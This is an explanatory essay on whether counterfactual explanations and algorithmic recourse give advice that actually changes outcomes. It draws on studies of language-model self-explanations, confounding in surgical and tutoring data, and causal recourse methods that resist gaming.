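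In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether the changes that models suggested would alter their predictions, and whether those changes were larger than necessary. They had seven language models make simple predictions, such as whether a house cost more than $1.5 million given its floor area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it had. Only 1,600 combinations were possible, so the researchers could ask a model about every one and map exactly where its answer changed.

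When the models were free to suggest any change, their suggestions nearly always flipped their predictions, but the changes were larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to make a cheaper house expensive, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time, with 10,000 square feet and four floors. Changes this extreme are of little use as advice, just as a team learns little from hearing that it would have scored better if everyone had done everything right.

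When asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models mostly suggested one that was too small. In a task predicting income from age and education, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 per cent. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32 per cent of the time on any of the three datasets.

Mayne and colleagues investigated why the suggestions failed. Inconsistent answers explained little. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91.4 per cent of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. Measuring the size of a change wasn't the main obstacle either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four options at least 98 per cent of the time. The researchers also read 30 of one model's written chains of reasoning and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer. The model treated the question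 as being about some other system. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

Larger models are much better at suggesting changes that alter their own predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model's suggested changes altered its own verdict in 4 per cent of cases, and the largest's did so in 89 per cent. Across all the models, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. All ten models are from older families, so the best current ones may well do better.

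Kalyvas and colleagues also had the model list the words behind its verdict and then change only those. This usually produced smaller edits, which overlapped more with the words people had marked as evidence. But the edits did not consistently work better, and for the largest Qwen model on film reviews the flip rate fell from 94 to 83 per cent. A trainer who judges suggestions by how sensible they sound could therefore prefer the less faithful ones.

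Medical cases have proved harder. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions. For each question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of the 900 attempts succeeded. In one success, a model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of the blood thinner heparin. The most common failure, in 385 attempts, was a plausible change that left the answer the same. For example, one model changed the sex of a patient with bowel disease from male to female and then gave the same answer.

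One model answered 82 per cent of the original questions correctly but produced a valid change only 10 per cent of the time. These figures are rough, because language models judged whether the changes were plausible and no clinician checked them. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, made most of those judgements.

The most encouraging result comes from a different test on newer models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, and tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its behaviour on altered versions of a case. The explanations improved predictions by 11 to 37 per cent on the study's scale. They also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on some useful information about itself. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations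 were highly misleading. That rate may be tolerable for a researcher studying the model over thousands of cases, but it is high for a team about to act on one piece of advice.

Training may reduce the error rate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training models on verified records of how edits to a prompt had changed their answers. The trained models became substantially better at predicting such effects, including in a type of test left out of training. But *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that training changes the model, so rewarding correct explanations of the old model's decisions may not produce correct explanations of the new model's decisions.

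A hospital could avoid the question of self-knowledge by keeping the graph model and using a language model only to phrase its suggestions. Somebody would still have to turn each suggestion back into an edit and run the graph model on the edited graph. This is impossible for some suggestions, such as "Respond more promptly" when the graph doesn't record who was answering whom, because they don't correspond to any particular edit.

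### When the prediction was wrong to begin with

A suggestion can pass all these tests, being faithful, stable and consistent across ten retrained models, and still be bad advice, because the model's errors carry over into it. Imagine a team that observers would rate 6 out of 7 for cooperation. The model predicts a 3 because the surgeon stood near a saw and the recording made a calm voice sound strained. Advising the surgeon to speak more clearly would be a faithful suggestion, since the edited record would score higher, but the surgeon would be correcting a fault that existed only in the prediction.

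Searching for the smallest change can make this worse, because it favours places where the prediction changes easily, and some of those places will reflect chance patterns in the few operations the model learned from. Rerunning the model cannot reveal this, because it compares the model only with itself. Martens and colleagues make the same distinction in lending, between why the system refused a person credit and why that person is not creditworthy. The faithfulness test can answer only the first question.

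## Would it also alter the real outcome?

A trainer who wonders what would have happened if a team had talked less could be asking any of three questions. Write X for the behaviour, Y for the real outcome, x for what the team did, x′ for what the advice suggests and E for an average. The trainer may want to know:

1. E[Y | X = x′], the average outcome among teams that happened to do x′. Recordings are enough to estimate this.
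2. E[Y | do(X = x′)], the average outcome if somebody got teams to do x′. This takes an experiment, or recordings plus assumptions about what causes what.
3. E[Y(x′) | X = x, Y = y], the outcome that one particular team, which did x and got y, would have had if it had done x′. This takes assumptions about how that team's result came about, and no experiment can fully check them.

A counterfactual explanation belongs with the first question, despite its name. A model fitted to recordings estimates E[Y | X = x′, Z = z], where Z is the rest of the record. This is the average outcome for teams with such a record. Rerunning the model on an edited record gives another estimate of the same kind.

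Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges the three questions as levels and argues that nobody can answer one using only information from a lower level. For example, a shop can't tell from years of sales records what would happen if it doubled a price, because past price rises happened under particular market conditions and customers may react differently when the shop raises the price on its own initiative.

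Collecting more recordings does not solve this. Beretta points out that any pattern linking two variables can be fitted perfectly by a model in which the first causes the second, and also by one in which the second causes the first. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues (2022) that, for almost all causal models, observations do not determine the answers to the second and third questions.

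The third question needs the most assumptions. Suppose we knew that an operation takes 90 minutes on average if the team talks and 96 if it doesn't, and that each operation runs over or under the average by some amount. A team that talked took 100 minutes, which is 10 over the average, so in silence it would have taken 96 + 10 = 106 minutes. But this assumes that whatever delayed the team by 10 minutes would have delayed it by 10 minutes in silence too. Nobody can check this, because the team can't go back and perform the same operation again.

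### An invented example

The difference between the first two questions can reverse the advice. Imagine 1,000 operations, half of them hard. Teams talk a lot in 80 per cent of the hard ones, because there is more to sort out, and in 20 per cent of the easy ones. In this imaginary hospital, talking helps:

| Case | Team | Operations | Chance of running late | Late operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
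| Hard | Talkative | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Hard | Quiet | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Easy | Talkative | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Easy | Quiet | 400 | 20% | 80 |

Consider a model whose only input is whether a team talked. Of the 500 talkative teams, 240 + 10 = 250 ran late, so the model predicts a 50 per cent risk for them. Of the 500 quiet teams, 80 + 80 = 160 ran late, so it predicts 32 per cent. Deleting the talk from a team's record lowers the predicted risk by 18 percentage points, so the advice to be quiet is faithful to the model.

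Suppose the talkative teams obey. Their operations are as hard as before, 400 hard and 100 easy, but the teams now face the risks of quiet teams:

(400 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2) ÷ 500 = 340 ÷ 500 = 68 per cent.

Their risk of running late rises from 50 to 68 per cent, although the model had predicted a fall to 32 per cent. The quiet teams had done well because four fifths of their cases were easy, and keeping quiet does not make a case easier.

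A model that also sees difficulty gets the direction right. For a talkative team in a hard case, it predicts that silence would raise the risk from 60 to 80 per cent. In an easy case, the risk would go from 10 to 20. To get from these figures to an average for the whole hospital, one weights each kind of case by how common it is. Pearl gives the general formula, with Z now standing for the confounder, in this case difficulty:

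P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values of z.

If every team kept quiet, 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 per cent would run late. If every team talked, 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 per cent would run late. The figure for silence is lower than the 68 per cent above because it covers all the teams, including those that used to talk, which had easier cases than average.

The formula works only if difficulty is the only confounder. As Pearl notes, data on these three variables cannot disprove that assumption. If the surgeon's experience also affected both talk and delay, the table could look the same and the corrected answer could still be wrong.

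### Confounders in real operating theatres

Difficulty does affect how much real teams talk, but the best evidence is about off-topic talk and shows the opposite effect from the invented example. In *More Than Talking About the Weekend*, Widmer, Keller and colleagues (2018) observed 125 abdominal operations at a European university hospital and recorded 1,396 conversations unrelated to the case. The median was 1.18 bouts of small talk an hour in operations the surgeons rated as easier and 0.73 in harder ones. During the main phase, talk about other work was also less frequent in harder operations, at 1.39 bouts an hour compared with 2.22 in easier ones.

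If that pattern holds elsewhere, a model that ignores difficulty would tend to overrate small talk, because small talk would be more common in operations that went smoothly. A missing confounder can therefore make a behaviour look better or worse than it is, and a trainer can't correct for it by assuming the advice is always biased in the same direction. Difficulty is also hard to measure here, because the surgeons rated it just after operating, and an operation that had gone badly may have seemed harder in hindsight.

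Talk also varies with the stage of the operation. *Dynamic patterns of communication and workload during cardiac surgery* reports that talk about the case peaks when the team connects the patient to the heart-lung machine and again when it disconnects them, while off-topic talk peaks when the team is closing the wound. A model given only a few minutes of an operation could therefore be using the talk partly to infer the stage.

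In the recordings that De Luca and colleagues used, the teams operate on a plastic knee, so difficulty probably varies less than it would in a hospital. But the teams consist of either expert surgeons or trainees, and the model's inputs include each person's role but not their experience. Trainees may well work more slowly and also prompt more explanation from whoever is leading. In that case, a model would associate a talkative leader with a slow operation even if the explanations didn't slow it down. This could explain the finding that democratic leaders lead slower operations, and 14 recordings are too few to rule it out.

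### Asking for help, and other misleading signs

Sometimes the outcome causes the behaviour. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The estimate may be quite good, because studying raises grades. But giving a student a few extra points doesn't change how long the student studied. A counterfactual explanation that a higher grade would have raised the predicted hours would still be correct about the teacher's model.

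In classrooms, the same mistake makes asking for help look harmful. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) covers a mathematics program that gives hints on request. Students who asked for hints unusually often scored lower on the final test, even after the researchers controlled for measured student characteristics. A model trained on these records could easily produce advice to ask for fewer hints. The study leaves open whether hints do some harm, but it is more likely that the scores were low because struggling students ask for more help. The researchers also estimated a 0.75 probability that the frequent askers gained more from the program than their classmates did.

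Whether this is reverse causation or confounding depends on which outcome we mean. If the outcome is the student's difficulty at the time, the difficulty causes the request. If the outcome is the score on a test a month later, the difficulty is a confounder, because it both lowers the score and prompts the request. In both cases, a student who stops asking still has the difficulty.

Vanacore, Groot and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring*, tried to remove this distortion. They studied a mathematics platform where students can open a text chat with a human tutor at any time, and compared 5,163 occasions on which a student did so with 91,449 attempts at the same problems by students who never used a tutor. Simple comparisons of this kind often make tutoring look harmful, so they trained a neural network to estimate from each student's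 previous answers what the student knew at that moment, and compared students with similar estimated knowledge. After this adjustment, tutoring raised the chance of getting the next problem right by about 4 percentage points, and the chance of getting the first problem on the next skill right by 2.7 points.

That result still depends on past answers capturing most of what makes a student ask for help. The researchers' check suggested that some distortion may remain and that the true benefit could be slightly larger.

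Teachers choose whom to help, too. *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (2026) found that help in one class session did not predict that a student would master more new skills in the next, but students who had just mastered new skills got less help afterwards, perhaps partly because teachers go to the students who need them most. An adviser who ignored this might tell teachers that their help achieves little. If teachers then helped less, the students who lost help would be those already behind.

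A surgical model could make the same mistake. The model in the May study by De Luca and colleagues predicts the length of a whole operation from three minutes of it. If those minutes come after something has gone wrong, a tense voice or a burst of talk may be the team's response to the delay rather than its cause.

A behaviour can also predict the outcome because it is a sign of something else that affects the outcome. Zhao and Hastie recount a well-known case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which an algorithm predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which protected them. Similarly, a surgeon rarely needs to ask for an instrument if the nurse has laid everything out. Few requests would then be a sign of good preparation, but telling the surgeon to stop asking would not improve the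 preparation.

This problem can persist even when the real causes are among the model's inputs. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so they knew exactly what made people renew. Advertising had no effect on renewal, but the company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded, both of which did affect renewal. The model had all three features and still relied heavily on advertising. Methods designed to keep models simple tend to do this, because using one feature that summarises two causes is simpler than using both causes. This makes little difference to forecasts, but a manager who followed the model would waste money on advertisements.

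### A better score and a worse result

A change can cause a score to rise without improving the outcome the score is meant to measure. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a lending example similar to the automated GitHub updates: people open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people start aiming at it.

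In teaching, the obvious measure is whether the student gets the next problem right, and the quickest way to improve it is to tell the student the answer. *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* raises this as one possible reason why the benefits of teachers' help did not carry over to the next session. Vanacore and colleagues partly guard against this by also looking at the next skill, where an answer to the previous problem is of little use. The effect there was smaller but still positive. However, it is still an effect on only one more problem, which is little evidence of what the student will remember at the end of the school year.

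Cutting small talk might save a surgical team a few minutes but do harm that a measure of operating time would miss. Widmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that small talk relaxes a team and helps its members work together, and some of the off-topic talk they recorded was about other patients who needed attention. They advise hospitals to support the way teams already adjust their talk to the demands of the operation, and not to try to suppress off-topic talk entirely.

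A randomised trial can't fix a bad outcome measure. It would reliably show that silence saves three minutes, but the hospital would still have to find out what it had lost by saving them.

### What is true on average may be false for this team

Even if the measure is good and an experiment has established the average effect, the advice goes to one team about one operation, and nobody can observe that operation both with and without the change. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* calls this obstacle by its usual name, "the fundamental problem of causal inference".

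If a perfect experiment confirmed the figures for the invented hospital, 60 of 100 hard operations would run late with talk and 80 would run late in silence. Silence does harm on average, but it might still have kept some of the 60 late teams on time. At one extreme, all 60 would have been late in silence as well, along with 20 others. At the other, silence would have kept 20 of the 60 on time and delayed all 40 of the teams that were on time with talk, which also makes 80 late. Silence would therefore have helped somewhere between none and a third of the teams that talked and ran late, and repeating the experiment on a million operations would not narrow that range.

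The simplest way around this is to assume that the effect is the same for everybody. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* describes this as the strongest assumption one could make. It is hardly plausible for advice on how to talk, because a quiet word from the leader may steady one nurse, while another may not hear it.

A less drastic approach is to estimate the average effect for cases that resemble the one at hand. Vanacore and colleagues' estimates for individual tutoring sessions ranged from a loss of 21 percentage points to a gain of 20. Some of that spread is probably estimation error, but students who knew less did seem to benefit more. The researchers also looked for behaviour that distinguished the good sessions, but how much the student talked was not consistently associated with a larger benefit. The study therefore gives little support to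 a system that advises tutors to get students talking, even though tutoring worked on average.

Such estimates are still averages over similar sessions. König and colleagues make the same distinction for recourse. An estimate for an individual requires the equations behind the map of what causes what, whereas the map alone is enough for a subgroup.

### When the model is right

A model's counterfactual can equal a causal effect, and it is possible to say fairly precisely when. Zhao and Hastie start from a common way of inspecting a model. One sets a single feature to the same value in every record, leaves everything else alone and averages the predictions. They noticed that this is the same calculation as Pearl's formula for an intervention. In the invented hospital, the model that saw difficulty would give 50 per cent for silence and 35 per cent for talk, which are the correct answers. The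 calculation gives the causal effect if:

- the model predicts accurately;
- the other inputs account for every common cause of the behaviour and the outcome;
- none of those other inputs is itself a result of the behaviour.

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, changing a feature alters a model's prediction on average if and only if that feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The proof assumes that the data include every relevant variable, none of the inputs results from the outcome, the model reproduces the probabilities exactly, and no two effects happen to cancel out. If some causes are missing from the data, changing a feature can alter the prediction on average even when the feature is not a cause. If a missing cause leaves no trace among the inputs, they consider a causal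 reading impossible.

Using a predictive model to work out what a change would do requires deciding which variables to hold constant, and that decision requires knowing what causes what. This is true even if the model contains all the information one needs, as some statisticians fairly say a sufficiently good one does. *Are predictive models enough?* (2026) concedes their point for a model of how every variable depends on all the others, provided there is plenty of data. But holding everything constant is often wrong. The article mentions a study of whether certain industrial chemicals cause heart disease, which adjusted for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood glucose and weight. If the chemicals cause it by raising blood pressure, that adjustment removes the effect the study was looking for.

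Editing one person's behaviour in a surgical graph leaves everyone else's reactions unchanged. If an edit adds a clear question from the leader but not the nurse's quicker answer, it omits much of the good the question might do. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) explains that changing one input while the others keep their original values shows only the direct effect on the prediction, not the indirect effects through the other inputs.

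A model's estimate is much more likely to match the real effect of a behaviour when something close to chance determines that behaviour. In the simulation by Dillon and colleagues, the model got the effect of the regional economy about right because the economy was unrelated to the customers' other characteristics. A randomised experiment creates this situation deliberately. If a trainer flips a coin to decide which teams to ask to keep quiet, hard cases end up in both groups about equally often, and comparing the groups gives the average effect of the request without having to model difficulty.

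Without a coin, one can try to isolate the part of the behaviour that the confounders don't explain. Dillon and colleagues demonstrate a method called double machine learning, which in the invented hospital would go like this:

1. Predict from difficulty how likely each team is to talk, and note how far its actual behaviour departs from that.
2. Predict from difficulty how likely each team is to run late, and note how far the actual result departs from that.
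3. See whether teams that talked more than expected ran late more or less than expected.

Here the answer would be 15 percentage points less, the difference between 50 and 35 per cent. In the subscription data, the same method correctly showed no evidence that advertising had an effect.

*Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* lists three assumptions that these methods depend on, and the surgical data would have trouble meeting any of them. The first is that no confounder is missing, but the data leave out experience. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of each treatment. The invented hospital had 100 quiet teams in hard operations, whereas the May study had only two slow operations in total. The third is that the treatment is unambiguous. "Talk less" could mean dropping the jokes or dropping the safety questions, and there is no reason to expect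 both to have the same effect.

### Can the advice be useful as a hypothesis?

Wachter and colleagues defended leaving causes out of their explanations. Accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and a person who only wants to check whether the bank has the right data about them may not need one. This defence works well for explanations but not for advice. Wachter and colleagues themselves suggest that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model may eventually help doctors choose a treatment.

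A more modest case for the surgical suggestions is that they give experts something to think about. A suggestion might point out that a team's conversation drifted around the time things slowed down, which the trainer might never have noticed. The trainer can then check the video to see whether the talk came before or after the delay, and whether the case was unusually hard. A wrong suggestion does little harm if it is easy to try and abandon.

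The expert protects against some kinds of error better than others. In the subscription example, the model also predicted that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. Nobody would add bugs to the product in response. But as Dillon and colleagues observe, the idea that more advertising brings more renewals is not obviously wrong, so the company might have discovered the mistake only after spending the money. Similarly, an experienced surgeon would probably accept the advice "Talk less and you will finish sooner", although it would be wrong in the invented hospital.

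An observational study of surgery found fewer wound infections when teams talked more about the task, and more infections when they chatted more towards the end of the operation. The researchers treated this as a hypothesis to investigate rather than telling surgeons to stop chatting. *StOP?*, the protocol for their randomised trial, sets out a plan to test whether a toolbox for structured communication during operations affects patients' outcomes.

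## Can a method recommend only changes that help?

A method can recommend only changes that help if it knows enough about what causes the outcome. König and colleagues compare three methods in their 2025 study. Each looks for the cheapest option that meets a condition:

- Counterfactual explanation: choose x′ to minimise c(x, x′), subject to L̂(x′) = 1.
- Causal recourse: choose a to minimise c(x, a), subject to P(L̂(Xᵖ) = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.
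- Improvement-focused causal recourse: choose a to minimise c(x, a), subject to P(Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

As before, x is the actual input, x′ is an altered one and c is the cost, while a is an action. L is the real outcome, which is 1 if the person is qualified and 0 if not. L̂ is the model's decision, which is 1 if it accepts the person. The superscript p marks values after the action, so Xᵖ is the person's new features and Lᵖ the new outcome. The chance of success the adviser requires is t. The last two conditions differ only in what counts as success, which is a favourable decision for causal recourse and being qualified for improvement-focused recourse.

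Suppose the rejected applicant for a programming job has neither a master's degree nor much GitHub activity, and the model accepts anyone who has either. Suppose also that getting the degree takes 100 units of effort, while raising the activity with the tool that files trivial updates takes 1.

A counterfactual explanation compares the two altered records. The model accepts both, so the method picks the cheaper one, more GitHub activity.

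Causal recourse starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here the arrows run from the degree to skill and from skill to GitHub activity. The method can therefore predict that a degree would probably increase her GitHub activity too, and that the tool would change only that activity. Including these knock-on effects makes the prediction more accurate, but either action gets her accepted and the tool is cheaper, so the method still recommends the tool.

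Improvement-focused recourse never recommends the tool, because her skill would stay the same. It recommends the degree if it is likely enough to make her qualified, and otherwise gives no advice.

Researchers call it gaming when an action changes the prediction but not the real outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid. Cough drops may hide a symptom and get a visitor admitted, but they don't lower the risk of infection the way a vaccination does.

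The three methods were tested on four simulated datasets. In the three datasets where gaming was possible and easy, hardly anyone improved by following counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. Both methods advised the programmers only to polish their GitHub profiles. Improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or work experience, which reliably made people qualified but took more effort.

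The applicant also wants the job. König and colleagues prove that, if the model's scores stay accurate for people who have taken the advice, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − s) ÷ (1 − s), where γ is the chance of improvement and s is the score needed for acceptance. With γ = 0.95 and s = 0.5, the chance is at least 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 90 per cent.

### What the methods must know

Causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse each come in two versions. The subpopulation version estimates the average effect of an action on similar people, and the individual version estimates its effect on the person being advised. The individual version needs a structural causal model, which adds equations to the graph for how each variable depends on its causes and on unrecorded influences.

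| Method | Subpopulation version | Individual version |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Only the model (there is just one version) | |
| Causal recourse | The model and a causal graph of its inputs | The model and a structural causal model of its inputs |
| Improvement-focused recourse | A causal graph that includes the real outcome | A structural causal model that includes the real outcome |

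The subpopulation versions also assume that there are no hidden confounders.

An example from König and colleagues shows how much the two versions can differ. Half the applicants have a degree. Their autonomy, which nobody records, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and people with one if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the rest only the qualified are. The model rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

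If everybody took a degree, 55 per cent would be qualified, so the subpopulation estimate gives a rejected applicant a 55 per cent chance of becoming qualified by taking one. This estimate can't take her lack of GitHub activity into account, because it may group people only by features that the action doesn't change, and a degree would change her activity. The individual estimate does use her inactivity, which implies that her autonomy is below 0.55. The degree would therefore make her qualified only if her autonomy is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the chance of that is 0.10 ÷ 0.55, or 18 per cent. An adviser who required an even chance of success would recommend the degree on the first estimate but not on the second.

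The individual version is better, but it needs equations that may be impossible to learn from data. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) show that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, and they propose the subpopulation version for cases where only the graph is known.

*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example that applies to any kind of support, such as tutoring. Suppose a person's score without support is U, which varies symmetrically around zero, and the pass mark is 1. With support, the score might be 1 + U or it might be 1 − U. Both equations produce the same spread of scores, so no survey or experiment of the usual kind can tell them apart. But someone who scored 0.5 without support would get 1.5 under the first equation and pass, while under the second they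 would get 0.5 and fail again.

Even the right equations do not settle what happens next time, because circumstances change. In another of Plečko and colleagues' examples, a student's exam score is:

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep.

Office hours count 1 if the student attended and 0 if not, the other three factors (ability, stress and sleep) vary around zero, and the pass mark is 1. A student who skipped office hours scored 0. If she had attended and everything else had been the same, she would have scored exactly 1 and passed. But the resit is two weeks later, and though her ability will be the same, her stress and sleep will have changed. If those two are drawn again at random, she has a 50 per cent chance of passing if she attends office hours and a 29 per cent chance if she skips them again. If students are also more stressed and sleep less before a resit, by one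 standard deviation each, her chance with office hours is only 14 per cent. Attending helps in every case, but an adviser who promised her a pass at the resit would be wrong at least half the time.

### When the causal graph is wrong

Suppose the adviser reasonably assumes that GitHub activity causes skill, because practice makes better programmers. Improvement-focused recourse would then treat the automatic updates as practice and recommend the tool that makes them.

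Data often can't show which of two linked factors causes the other. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are linked. Savings may reduce debt, or debt may prevent saving. Both explanations fit the same records, but the easiest action under each one leads to a refusal if the other is true. A slightly harder action, which changes both savings and debt, works either way.

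Li and colleagues built a strict method that recommends an action only if it works under every candidate graph, and a relaxed one that lets it fail under some of them. They compared the two on 1,000 simulated people, with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs:

| The action must work under | People offered advice | People for whom it worked |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| At least 16 of the 20 | 436 | 184 |

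The relaxed method advised 95 more people, but 67 fewer succeeded. All 436 pieces of advice had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, but the true graph can be among the four under which the advice may fail. Success here means only that the model's decision changed, so the number of people who really improved could be even lower.

The strict method often finds no action to recommend. In a loan simulation where applicants could not change their savings directly, it found an action for 20 per cent of applicants when there were four candidate graphs, but for only 2 per cent when there were eight. That is frustrating for the applicants, but an adviser who can't tell whether an action will work arguably should not recommend it.

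Hidden confounders are a harder problem, because the true graph may not be among the candidates. One approach is to calculate a range for the effect instead of a single figure, as *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) does for variables that take a limited number of values. If even the bottom of the range is good enough, the advice works on average. The adviser still has to supply the graph and say which variables may share a hidden cause.

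### When many people follow the advice

Advice that works for one person may stop working when hundreds follow it. Companies refit their models as new data come in, and those data will include people who acted on the advice. If many applicants install the GitHub tool, GitHub activity stops distinguishing good programmers from bad ones. The next model may give activity no weight, and the company may then reject the applicants who inflated theirs.

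König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the refitted model still accepts everyone whom the original model would have accepted. This must hold however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that it does hold if

A ⊥ Lᵖ | Xᵖ,

where A is the recommended action and ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, once the company knows a person's new features, learning what she was advised to do reveals nothing more about whether she is qualified. If there are no hidden confounders, this condition can fail in only two ways.

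One is that the advice changes an effect of the outcome, as the GitHub tool does. The other is less obvious, because it can spoil even advice to take a degree. It arises when the decision or the advice depends on an effect of the outcome. In the autonomy example, the model rejected people partly because they were inactive on GitHub, and this singled out people with low autonomy. Of the original degree holders, 55 per cent were qualified, but of those who take the degree on advice, only 18 per cent will be. If the newcomers make up a fifth of the degree holders in the new data, the refitted model estimates

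0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 55 ≈ 48 per cent.

The threshold is 50, so the model now rejects everyone with a degree and GitHub activity, including people who had both all along.

A company can rule out both problems by keeping effects such as GitHub activity out of the model and the advice, although this may make the model much less accurate. If the model does use effects, advice that acts only on causes is sure to stay valid in two situations. The first is when the unrecorded influences are drawn afresh before the next decision, as the weather is. The second is when they stay the same but enter the equations in a simple way, such as by addition, so that the old and new records reveal the same information about them.

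König and colleagues tested the three methods in five artificial settings and one based on real data about students' first-year college grades. They refitted each model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. With counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, refitting reduced the share of these people whom the model accepted by 79 to 98 percentage points in five of the six settings, and by 1 to 16 points in the other. With improvement-focused recourse, the share did not fall in any setting. They deliberately made gaming easier than improving and gave the methods the correct causal model, so the experiments show how badly gaming can backfire but don't measure how often real advice amounts to gaming.

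Offering recourse can also hurt the company. König and colleagues cite Fokkema and others (2024), who showed that even the best possible classifier typically becomes less accurate once people receive recourse. One likely reason is that the advice that takes the least effort to follow moves people only just past the threshold, where the classifier is least certain.

Avasarala and colleagues try to choose the model and the advice together. In their set-up, a lender scores applicants, the applicants act on its advice, and the effects spread through a causal graph to their other features and to the real outcome. The lender then retrains the model, and the cycle repeats. The aim is a stable model, which stays the same when retrained on the population it has produced. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a stable model is not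 necessarily the best one, because another model might make fewer errors on the population it would itself produce. Finding that model is usually much harder.

On partly simulated loan data, full retraining converged on a stable model when people responded weakly to the advice, but not when they responded strongly. On records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, it converged at every response strength tested. The stable model also outperformed one trained as if nobody would respond, and by a wider margin as the response got stronger. But Avasarala and colleagues assume that the lender already knows the causal graph, and leave learning it to future work.

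### When places are limited

The threshold can move even when nobody refits the model. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 places. The lowest successful score is 70, and the company tells the other 60 applicants that they need a 70. Twenty of them work hard and reach exactly 70. Sixty people now have at least 70, but there are still only 40 places, and nearly all go to the people who had them before.

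Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, found the same thing in tests on real and artificial data. Advice aimed at the old threshold took effort to follow and hardly improved people's chances compared with doing nothing. Aiming higher helped but took more effort. In one test on Californian income data, when each rejected applicant had a personal target, allowing six times as much effort raised the share who got in from 10 to 51 per cent. Giving everyone the same higher target did about as well with little more than half the effort.

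The gains were also uneven between men and women. On another income dataset, the method recommended action to 84 per cent of the eligible men and 67 per cent of the eligible women, and the men's chances rose about twice as much as the women's.

When the number of places is fixed, each person who gets in by following advice takes a place from someone else. Society at least gains more good programmers if the advice improved people's skills, but it gains nothing from effort spent gaming the score. Surgical teams do not usually compete for a high rating, so this problem would arise mainly if a hospital ranked its trainees or a teacher graded on a curve.

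### Would it work for teams?

For a surgical team, L could be 1 if the operation goes well for the patient, and a could be a change in how people talk. Improvement-focused recourse would not recommend speaking in a clearer voice if clarity were only a sign of good cooperation. That would be an advance on the methods De Luca and colleagues have published, none of which uses a causal graph.

But somebody would have to supply a causal graph showing whether off-topic talk makes a team lose track of the operation, whether losing track leads to off-topic talk, or whether an inexperienced leader causes both. König and colleagues acknowledge that such graphs are rarely available and that it is hard to test for hidden confounders, such as experience, which is missing from the surgical data.

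People in a conversation also influence each other. A leader's sharp tone makes the nurse hesitate, and the hesitation makes the leader sharper. All the methods above require a graph without loops. Giving each person a separate node for every 15 seconds removes the loops but creates many variables, and even five variables can be connected without loops in 29,281 ways. Li and colleagues had 128 observations and a short list of candidate graphs, whereas the surgical studies had 14 or 15 operations and no such list.

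The method also stops people from gaming the model, but they can still game a poor outcome measure. König and colleagues list vaguely defined outcomes, such as a job candidate's quality, among the open problems for their approach.

Refitting the model would have a different effect here than in hiring. Suppose trainees learn to sound calm because the system rewards it. Nobody loses a job when the next model stops rewarding calm voices, but the trainees would have learned to hide a strained voice, which may have been a useful warning that an operation was in trouble.

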